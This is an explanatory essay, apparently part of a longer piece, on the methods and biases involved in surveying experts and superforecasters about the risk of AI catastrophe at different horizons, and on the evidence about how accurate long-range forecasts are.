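Her first argument is persuasive for a median of 5% but weaker for estimates about early dates. Grace herself suspects that many of the survey's 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a percent. That hardly affects a median of 5%, but LEAP's median for 2030 is 0.3%, well within the range where people may not distinguish between small numbers.

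Nobody seems to have tested whether odds and examples lower estimates more for some horizons than for others, and the public survey's comparison covered only 2100. If they cut the estimates for 2030 and 2100 by the same factor, the proportional rise between the two dates would stay the same. If they mainly affected people who wanted to say "very unlikely", the 2030 estimates would fall further, because more people feel that way about the next few years, and the curve would become steeper. Respondents who chose the lowest example for every date would produce a flat curve.

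Superforecasters' answers fit the second possibility. They seem comfortable with tiny numbers, since their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million even without a list of examples. Their estimate for 2100 was 3,800 times as high as their estimate for 2030, compared with 150 times for the AI experts. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups disagree about AI in many other ways. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the "1-in-X" question on either group.

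### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

Some people answer 50% because they have no idea how likely an event is, rather than because they think it is as likely as not. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) studied surveys in which suspiciously many people gave 50% for fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. The extra answers appeared when people could write in any number, and disappeared when they saw a scale with explicit options. Many people had apparently written 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", in the sense of "I don't know". *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) also reports fewer of these answers with an explicit numerical scale.

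This habit could inflate long-range estimates in particular, because people know less about 2100 than about 2030. Suppose 2% of a panel answers 50% for 2030 out of ignorance, and 10% does so for 2100. If everyone else gives LEAP's medians, the average becomes 1.3% for 2030 and 9.5% for 2100. The 2100 figure goes up by more percentage points, but the 2030 figure more than quadruples, so the increase from 2030 to 2100 shrinks from seventeenfold to about sevenfold.

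The effect on medians is different. If the other answers vary as widely as assumed earlier (a factor of ten for one standard deviation), the median for 2030 rises only from 0.3% to 0.32%, while the median for 2100 rises from 5% to about 6.9%. The 2100 median would then be about 22 times the 2030 median. "Fifty-fifty" answers could therefore make a published curve somewhat steeper, but they would have to be very common to explain most of the rise from 2030 to 2100.

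Using 50% to mean "I don't know" could also explain some of the difference between answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. If researchers ask how likely AGI is by a given year, a person who has no idea when it will arrive can write 50% for any year they name. If the researchers ask instead for the year by which AGI is 50% likely, the same person has to express ignorance by choosing a year.

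### The pull towards equal shares

When a survey lists several outcomes, people tend to start by giving each an equal probability and then adjust too little, as Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described in 2005. Estimates would drift towards 20% each with five options and 50% each with two.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The averages were 24%, 28%, 17%, 13% and 18%. The groups that mostly did technical work on AI gave only 6% and 8% to the worst outcome, so many respondents clearly moved away from 20%, even though the overall averages look like a slightly adjusted even split.

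ESPAI offers a better test because its respondents answered both a similar five-part question and a direct one about extinction or disempowerment. They gave the worst of the five outcomes an average probability of 9%. On the direct question, which had no time limit and only two possible outcomes, the average was 16.2%. A pull towards equal shares would produce a difference in this direction, because an even split gives each outcome 20% in the first question and 50% in the second. If that pull were the whole explanation, respondents would on average have given about a quarter of the weight to the even split, and their underlying estimate would be about 5.5%.

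Not everyone can have given a quarter of the weight to 50%, because anyone who did would have answered at least 12%, and the median answer to the direct question was 5%. Either a minority were pulled strongly toward 50%, or the averages differ because the two questions describe somewhat different outcomes.

The same reasoning limits how much this tendency could have affected LEAP. Even if the median expert's real estimate were zero at both dates, the weight on an even split would be only 0.6% for the 2030 answer of 0.3% and 10% for the 2100 answer of 5%. An equal weight at both dates would add the same number of percentage points to both estimates and make the rise look smaller. The weight would have to be much larger for 2100 to exaggerate the rise, which is possible if experts fall back on an even split when they know little.

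The effect would change again if a survey listed periods as options. Suppose experts had to divide 100% among a first catastrophe by 2030, one between 2031 and 2050, one between 2051 and 2100, and none this century. An even split would imply a 25% risk by 2030 and 75% by 2100. Averaging the two, with 1% of the weight on the even split and 99% on LEAP's medians, would raise the 2030 figure from 0.3% to about 0.55%, but the 2100 figure only from 5% to 5.7%.

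## What elicitation methods can and cannot correct

Researchers can improve a survey's wording and response scale, but they can't yet check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome. Forecasting tournaments normally rely on that check to give people a reason to think hard and answer honestly. Several methods are meant to replace it when the outcome is decades away, but they correct careless answers better than mistakes that most of a panel shares.

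### Why honesty pays when a question resolves

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows three possible answers from a forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score the forecaster expects |
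|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The honest answer has the best expected score. If *q* is the forecaster's real belief and *p* is the stated probability, the expected score is:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when the stated probability matches their belief. Stating a higher or lower probability makes the expected score worse.

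Paying forecasters by Brier score gives them little financial reason to distinguish between small probabilities, even when a question resolves on time. Suppose a forecaster loses $1,000 for each point of Brier score and believes the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.3%. Reporting 3% instead would cost 73 cents on average, and reporting 0.03% would cost less than a cent. A logarithmic rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes such errors more heavily.

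A prize for accuracy cannot reward a correct forecast of extinction by 2100, because nobody would be left to collect it. A forecaster who cares only about the prize should therefore answer 0%, whatever they believe. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would leave people to judge the forecasts, but few of today's forecasters will be alive in 2100 to collect a prize.

Prediction markets have a similar weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, points out that traders' money stays locked up until a question resolves. For example, a contract that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2100 might sell for 12 cents. A trader who is certain it won't happen can bet against it by putting up 88 cents, and will receive $1 after 74 years. That is a return of less than 0.2% a year, so hardly anyone would bother to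 correct the price. The same bet on a contract for 2030 would return about 3% a year. Markets could therefore overstate distant risks more than near ones, making prices rise with the horizon even if traders' own risk estimates did not.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring evaluates forecasts against other people's forecasts when the outcome isn't available. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person for how closely they predict the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

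They illustrate the reasoning with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could win by writing zero without doing any work. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person always does careful research, and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, they would lose the prize by making a lazy guess.

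To test the method, Karger and colleagues used ten questions that would resolve within four weeks, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided online participants into three groups, and 1,284 participants remained after exclusions. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, and another competed to match a panel of superforecasters. The third could win a prize only by lottery.

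The researchers measured each person's error relative to the lottery group's average, so more negative numbers mean more accurate forecasts. The median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates instead of only the middle one, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51). Both methods beat the lottery on both measures, so predicting a skilled panel's forecasts seems to make people try harder.

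The experiment is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. Its superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the participants who tried to match them had an indirect incentive to be accurate. When a question won't resolve for decades, the two teams can be scored only on how well they predict each other's forecasts.

### When the best answer is the popular one

Reciprocal scoring can reward conformity. Suppose an expert believes the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 12% but expects the other team's median to be 2%. To win the prize, the expert should write 2%. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, people also care about being right, and an expert who cared equally about both goals would write 7%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that each person's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about everyone else's answer, but that assumption fails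 once people know that they disagree.

The same incentive can lead forecasters to ignore information that they think others lack. Karger and colleagues suggest countering this with large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that the whole team misses it. That helps when few people know a fact, but XPT participants shared their arguments openly and still disagreed. A larger team won't lead a forecaster to expect teammates who have already rejected an argument to accept it.

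The XPT reduced the pressure to conform by collecting participants' own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's. Someone could report a 12% risk and still score well by predicting that the superforecasters would say 2%. But the separation also weakened the incentive to make their own forecasts accurate, because the reciprocal score depended only on their predictions of others.

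Among both experts and superforecasters, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. If people who predict others' forecasts well also predict events well, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

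The superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views. They predicted experts' views about as well as the experts did. Hadshar suggests that this may be because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which would help anyone whose own view was already close to the median. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, so these proponents would have scored badly even if they were right about AI.

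*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2022) recommends using such scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. It also proposes using them to judge how informative a question is or how insightful an explanation is. These uses are more natural because people's opinions partly determine whether an explanation is persuasive but don't affect whether an asteroid hits the Earth.

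### The correction to LEAP's first report

LEAP also asked experts to predict other people's answers. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Nobody can objectively settle which of three long descriptions fits the world best, so experts estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one in December 2030. The average estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%, which LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, wrongly presented as the experts' probability of rapid progress.

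After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute changed the wording of its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the best match.

A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 5% to choose it if it doesn't. The average vote the expert expects is about 24%, close to the expert's probability. But if the expert reports the most likely vote, the answer is 5%. Another expert might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. That expert would answer 23% while giving rapid progress almost no chance.

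The correction matters for the risk curve because the conditional forecasts must be weighted by real probabilities. If rapid progress is given a weight of 23%, it accounts for about three-quarters of LEAP's risk by 2030 and just under half by 2100. If the chance is really 10%, those shares fall to a third and a fifth. The correction doesn't change LEAP's direct estimates of catastrophe, which don't use these weights.

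### Short-term questions about long-term risk

Another approach is to find questions that will resolve soon and whose answers would change people's long-range forecasts. Researchers choose these questions by calculating the value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their view. Once the questions resolve, researchers can score the short-term forecasts in the usual way to see whose were closer.

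The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of someone who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. This person thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their estimate will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 25%, as it must be for someone with consistent beliefs. A question can be uninformative because neither answer would change the estimate much, or because the only answer that would is very unlikely.

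The question in this example is 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the participants on each side of the adversarial collaboration had a question at least this useful to them, but the two sides' best questions were mostly different. Concerned participants learned most from questions about whether researchers could make AI safe, and sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. Even the best question for both sides would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

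Whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk was a highly informative question for both groups. The institute thinks this is most likely because people would see it as a sign of new evidence if someone they trust changed their mind. But forecasters who all wait for each other to update could all stay wrong, much as they could under reciprocal scoring.

*All Forecasting Is Conditional Forecasting* notes that people who disagree often see the world in different terms, so asking both sides how the same events would affect their forecasts may miss what divides them. For example, someone who compares AI to a more intelligent species may need different questions from someone who thinks about how slowly institutions change, and neither may find the other's questions useful.

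### Conditional trees

A conditional tree organises short-term questions into a path towards the long-term outcome. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. They then named an event that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change this estimate, and gave their new estimate if the event happened. They usually repeated the process for later dates.

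The interviewers had planned to use 2030, 2050 and 2070 but let participants choose their own dates, because the planned ones didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly. A tree can therefore show when a forecaster expects the important events to happen, which a single figure for 2100 doesn't show.

The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how the answers would affect their views. Of the 13 interview questions compared with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, nine were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions.

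Even the best questions would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The best question overall asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, and its answer would resolve about 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best question for 2030 would resolve about 3.6%. It asked whether AI systems would seriously restrict the rights of many people in a country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. The best popular question would resolve less than 0.3%.

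Eight people are a small sample, and they spent at most a minute on each question. Their answers are also predictions about their own future opinions. Someone who predicts they will become much more worried after a certain event may find a reason not to when it happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this starting in 2030, when the first questions resolve.

Trees could also introduce error. Describing a path to extinction in detail can make it seem more likely, as support theory predicts, so a long-range estimate may rise during the interview even if the expert has learned nothing new.

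### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Structured expert elicitation improves how expert judgments are collected rather than relying on a substitute outcome. RAND researchers developed one form, the Delphi method, in the 1950s and 1960s, and MIT's study of 24 AI risks used it. The method's anonymous rounds make it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds an open discussion. Experts research the question and give a private estimate, often with a lower and upper limit. They then see each other's anonymous answers, discuss the evidence and what the question means, and privately estimate again. The organisers average these final estimates, so the experts don't have to agree on one.

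Both methods can correct some of the errors that affect risk curves. An expert who had read "by 2030" as the start of the year would probably discover the mistake in discussion. So would someone who had missed a time limit, or who had given loss of control a higher probability than extinction from all AI causes. Neither method can correct an error that everyone shares. If a whole panel relies on the same vague story about 2100, discussion may only make its members more confident.

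Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives the values that they think the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one answer fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. If eight answers fall below the lowest value or above the highest, the expert was overconfident.

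Cooke's method weights each expert by multiplying a score for calibration by a score for how narrow their ranges are. An expert can't earn a high weight with uselessly wide ranges, and a poorly calibrated expert may get no weight. The method works best when the test questions resemble the real one. For example, an engineer who accurately estimates the failure rates of known valves may well be good at estimating the rate for a new one.

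There are no comparable test questions for AI catastrophe by 2100. Organisers could ask about next year's benchmark scores or investment in data centres, but the answers would mainly show how well experts follow current trends. They would be little evidence of whether someone can judge how a society would cope with machines that don't exist yet. Small probabilities are also hard to test. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.3% to each of 1,000 events. If the estimates are right, only about three should happen, so a test with 20 questions would provide almost no evidence of whether they were too low.

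The XPT's short-term results suggest that such a test might settle little. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Weights based on those results would treat the groups nearly equally, even though the superforecasters' median risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%. An equal average of the two medians is about 7%, but it doesn't explain why the groups disagree.

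The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion about AGI. It finds no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or to superforecasters' skill at forecasting. It also cites an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. Language models wrote most of the review's prose, and the researchers directed the work and checked the facts and citations.

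### Medians and means

The method researchers use to combine forecasts can change how steeply risk appears to rise. The table shows an invented panel whose medians match LEAP's for 2030 and 2100.

| | By 2030 | By 2100 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.01% | 0.5% | 50-fold |
| Forecaster B | 0.1% | 2% | 20-fold |
| Forecaster C | 0.3% | 5% | 17-fold |
| Forecaster D | 1% | 15% | 15-fold |
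| Forecaster E | 20% | 60% | 3-fold |
| Median | 0.3% | 5% | 17-fold |
| Mean | 4.3% | 16.5% | 4-fold |

Forecaster E's estimate accounts for more than nine-tenths of the mean for 2030, so the mean rises almost as slowly as E's estimates. If E had answered 90% for 2100, the mean would be 22.5%, but the median would still be 5%.

The median is safer than the mean when extreme answers may come from typing errors or from people who write 50% to mean "I don't know". Karger and colleagues chose it for reciprocal scoring so that a few outliers couldn't decide the result. But the median doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are, even when they have good reasons. An official who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that E is right adds 12 percentage points to the risk by 2100.

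A compromise is to take the geometric mean of the odds. An event's odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Multiplying the five forecasters' odds, taking the fifth root and converting back to a probability gives about 0.38% by 2030 and 6.3% by 2100, again a rise of about 17-fold. This method uses everyone's answer without letting one high estimate dominate, but a single answer of exactly 0% would reduce the result to zero.

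The mean can also create a declining hazard that no forecaster expects. If every forecaster assumes a constant hazard but they disagree about its level, the mean implies a hazard that falls over time, just as the estimate of a single forecaster who is unsure of the level does. The median avoids this. A survey that reports only one of the two can therefore mislead readers about how forecasters expect the hazard to change.

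### Whether to ask for numbers at all

Some people argue that researchers shouldn't ask for these probabilities at all. If nobody can score a forecast for 2100, a figure such as 5% may look like a measurement when it is closer to a general feeling. Readers tend to remember the number and forget how the risk was defined, who was asked and how uncertain the estimate was. The RAND review notes that published forecasts affect funding and regulation, so they can also influence the outcomes they predict.

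Defenders of elicitation reply that decisions already depend on guesses about risk, even when nobody writes them down. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that policy disagreements on such a complicated subject become much harder to discuss without a reference set of probabilities. For example, two officials may both call the risk "low" when one means 5% and the other means one in a million.

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a programme that would cut a tenth off the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people and the risk is 0.3%, as LEAP estimates, the programme would prevent 240,000 deaths on average, at about $4,200 each. If the risk is 0.01%, as the XPT superforecasters estimated, it would prevent 8,000, at $125,000 each. Rich countries often spend more than that to prevent a death. An official who rejects the programme as too expensive must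 think the risk is much lower still or the programme wouldn't work, and either belief is a guess about probability.

The example also shows why better risk estimates may matter less than they seem to, since the programme looks worthwhile at both figures even though one is thirty times the other. A sceptic in the adversarial collaboration similarly said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. The RAND review recommends preparing for plausible and serious scenarios without waiting for experts to agree on their probabilities, as military planners do.

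The decision depends on whether the programme would cut the risk by a tenth, which an overall risk estimate can't show. Asking forecasters for the risk with and without a policy can mislead, because governments often act when things are already going badly. In an example from Karger and colleagues, a forecaster might predict more COVID-19 deaths if a government requires masks, because such rules are more likely during a severe outbreak. Their solution is to ask what would happen if the policy began immediately and everything else stayed the same at first.

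Experts could use the same method to estimate AI risk by 2100 with and without a particular safety rule. Nobody could score either estimate this century. But if vague thinking about distant dates doubled both estimates, the rule would still appear to reduce risk by the same percentage.

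## How forecast accuracy changes with the horizon

Forecasts usually become less accurate as the horizon lengthens, but how quickly depends heavily on the subject. Nobody has a record of past accuracy for forecasts that run to 2100, and no method of eliciting forecasts can replace one. The longest useful record comes from experts who made forecasts up to 25 years ahead in 1988 and 1997.

### Calibration and discrimination

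A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose 20 out of 100 governments will fall, and a forecaster gives each of them a 20% chance. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone tell which governments will fall. That takes discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

In the invented example below, a forecaster makes 100 forecasts at each horizon, and 20 of the events happen each time.

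| Years ahead | Forecasts | Events that happen | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% for 20 events, 5% for 80 | 16 of the 20, 4 of the 80 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 30% for 50 events, 10% for 50 | 15 of the 50, 5 of the other 50 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 20% for all 100 | 20 of the 100 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The last column measures discrimination. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. Perfect discrimination gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

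The Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts, combines calibration and discrimination:

Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − resolution

Here *b* is the share of events that happen. When forecasts are grouped by their stated probability, calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and *b*, so it measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. In the example, calibration error is always zero and *b*(1 − *b*) is always 0.16. Resolution falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and then to zero, so the forecaster stays calibrated but eventually can't tell likely events from unlikely ones at all.

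Forecasts of catastrophe could be well calibrated without showing which catastrophes are more likely. Someone who gave each of twenty feared technologies a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 would be well calibrated if one of them did, but the forecasts would not help an official decide which of the twenty to prepare for.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser searched for evidence on forecasts at least ten years ahead. He explained why he had learned so little in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

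Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000, but the two sources researchers found for the true figure gave different numbers, and one covered only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities. Without them, nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident or had correctly judged each event to be 50% likely. Few of the old exercises included a simple baseline, such as extending the current trend, so a good score may only mean that the questions were easy.

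Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but the scoring method produced strange results because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that would make up a deep-space communications network in 1985. The researchers marked it wrong by 13 years because the network had already looked like that in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

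### Expert Political Judgment

Philip Tetlock's research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) avoided most of these problems. Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions, such as whether a country's ruling party would keep its majority or whether growth would speed up or slow down. Short-term forecasts looked one or two years ahead, and long-term ones usually looked three to five. The next table converts the scores that Open Philanthropy reproduces into more familiar units.

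| | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

As the horizon lengthened, experts' calibration hardly changed, but their discrimination fell by about a fifth. Non-experts (people forecasting outside their own field) became slightly better calibrated. Tetlock later wrote, correctly, that experts' accuracy had declined towards chance five years out, but it was already fairly close to chance at one or two years.

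The Good Judgment Project, the later tournament in which Tetlock and Mellers identified superforecasters, covered shorter periods, mostly one to six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, although forecasts made about a year ahead are limited evidence for extrapolating to 2100.

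### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few experts for forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people had estimated the chance that, within 5, 10 and 25 years, each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions about nuclear weapons and 40 more about whether borders would change or regions secede.

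Forecasters worked under poor conditions, spending about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were 0%. The researchers counted people as experts if a good part of their career had involved the subject or, in 1997, if they had written about it. That gave 15 experts on nuclear proliferation and 9 on borders.

The table compares their Brier scores with those of a rule that always predicts the true average frequency for each period. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the rule is a hard benchmark to beat.

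| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear proliferation:** share of events that happened | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Average-frequency rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Border changes:** share of events that happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Average-frequency rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

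All the scores get worse with time, partly because of how often the events happened. More borders had changed after 25 years than after five, which makes the outcomes more uncertain and worsens the score even of a forecaster who hasn't lost any skill. Comparing forecasters with the rule accounts for this. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the rule's at five years and about an eighth lower at 25. On proliferation, the experts' error was still about half the rule's after 25 years.

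AUC, which measures how well forecasters separate likely from unlikely events, shows a similar pattern. In a 2024 follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that the proliferation experts' AUC barely fell, from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On border changes, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Non-experts therefore had a higher AUC forecasting nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead than anyone had forecasting border changes five years ahead.

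The border forecasts are also a real example of discrimination weakening while the average forecast stays about right. At both 5 and 25 years, forecasters underestimated the overall frequency of border changes by only about three percentage points. But between the two horizons, non-experts' average forecast rose from 4% to 14% for borders that stayed the same, and only from 37% to 41% for borders that changed. They correctly expected more change over the longer period, but gave much of the extra probability to borders that didn't change.

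### Why some subjects stay predictable

In a commentary that Tetlock and colleagues discuss, the political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that experts do well when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs suitable material, technical skill and a government willing to accept sanctions. An expert in 1988 or 1997 could check each country against those conditions. On average, the experts gave North Korea a 72% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and Taiwan 1%. Borders, however, can change through civil war, invasion, referendum or negotiation, and an expert on one dispute may know little about the next.

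An AI catastrophe has features of both subjects. Experts can track chips, data centres and model abilities, much as proliferation experts tracked reactors. But they have no earlier AI catastrophe to learn from, while proliferation experts could study several earlier nuclear powers. Nobody knows which conditions an AI catastrophe would require, or whether it could happen in several separate ways.

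The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance of success, and describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history". It shows that accurate forecasts 25 years ahead are possible, but it is a poor guide to how accurate they usually are. Experts also gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power. They would still have been ahead of non-experts if Iran had been counted as one, and a wider arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya would have reduced their lead but not eliminated it.

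When forecasters gave at least 10% for the first five years, most of their answers for later dates were lower than a constant hazard would imply. Proliferation experts came closest to the correct calculation. The low later answers support the idea that insensitivity to the horizon flattens forecasts, even among people who see all the dates together and have just read that cumulative risk can't fall. The forecasters may also have expected the danger to decline, but Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern.

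Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, and most at 25 years. This somewhat supports using panels to estimate distant risks, though averaging cancels only the errors that differ between people.

### When the event has never happened

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Nuclear use is more like an AI catastrophe, since it hadn't happened for half a century and would change the world.

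| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The experts gave lower estimates for the first two periods, and they scored better because no nuclear war had occurred by 2022. Their average Brier score was 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others. But the two groups gave almost the same estimates for 50 and 100 years, so knowing which group has been more accurate so far doesn't change the estimate for 2097.

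The experts' lead also depends on there having been no nuclear war. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. When a disaster is rare, people who give it a low probability will have the better record until it happens, whether or not they judged the danger correctly. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no war in those 25 years.

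Scoring AI catastrophe forecasts will have the same problem. If no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, the XPT superforecasters' 0.01% will score better than the AI experts' 0.35%. But the superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.99% chance and the experts gave it 99.65%, so it would provide almost no evidence about which group understood the danger better.

### Forecasts on websites and about grants

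Forecasting websites have much larger collections of scored predictions, though few reach beyond five years. Charles Dillon analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. PredictionBook's users are hobbyists who write the questions and judge the outcomes themselves.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
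| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Forecasts with the longest horizons had the best scores. The last column shows the score a perfectly calibrated person would expect after giving the same probabilities. This expected score improves as the probabilities move towards 0% or 100%. The gap between the actual and expected scores is about 0.02 at every horizon. This suggests that scores improved because the longer questions were ones on which more confident forecasts, mostly low ones, turned out to be reasonable, and not because people were better calibrated on them.

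At long range, events consistently happened less often than people predicted. Dillon fitted a correction to half the data from people with at least 25 forecasts. The correction lowers a 50% forecast to 45% for horizons under a year and to 32% for those over five years. One possible reason is that most questions ask whether something interesting will happen, and people may be reluctant to give a plausible event a very low probability when it has years to happen.

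That correction clearly doesn't work for small probabilities, since it would turn a 5% forecast into about −7%, and Dillon recommends treating it with caution. It is therefore a poor basis for concluding that AI risk estimates for 2100 are too high. The direction of the error also varies. In the 25-year study, forecasters overestimated proliferation by about six percentage points and underestimated border changes by about three.

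On Metaculus, where moderators decide the outcomes, forecasts were less accurate further from the outcome. Across 798 questions, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.151 within a year of the outcome and about 0.17 earlier than that. Very few of the site's questions can be used to measure accuracy over longer periods, and *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* counted only eight that could be scored five years before they resolved.

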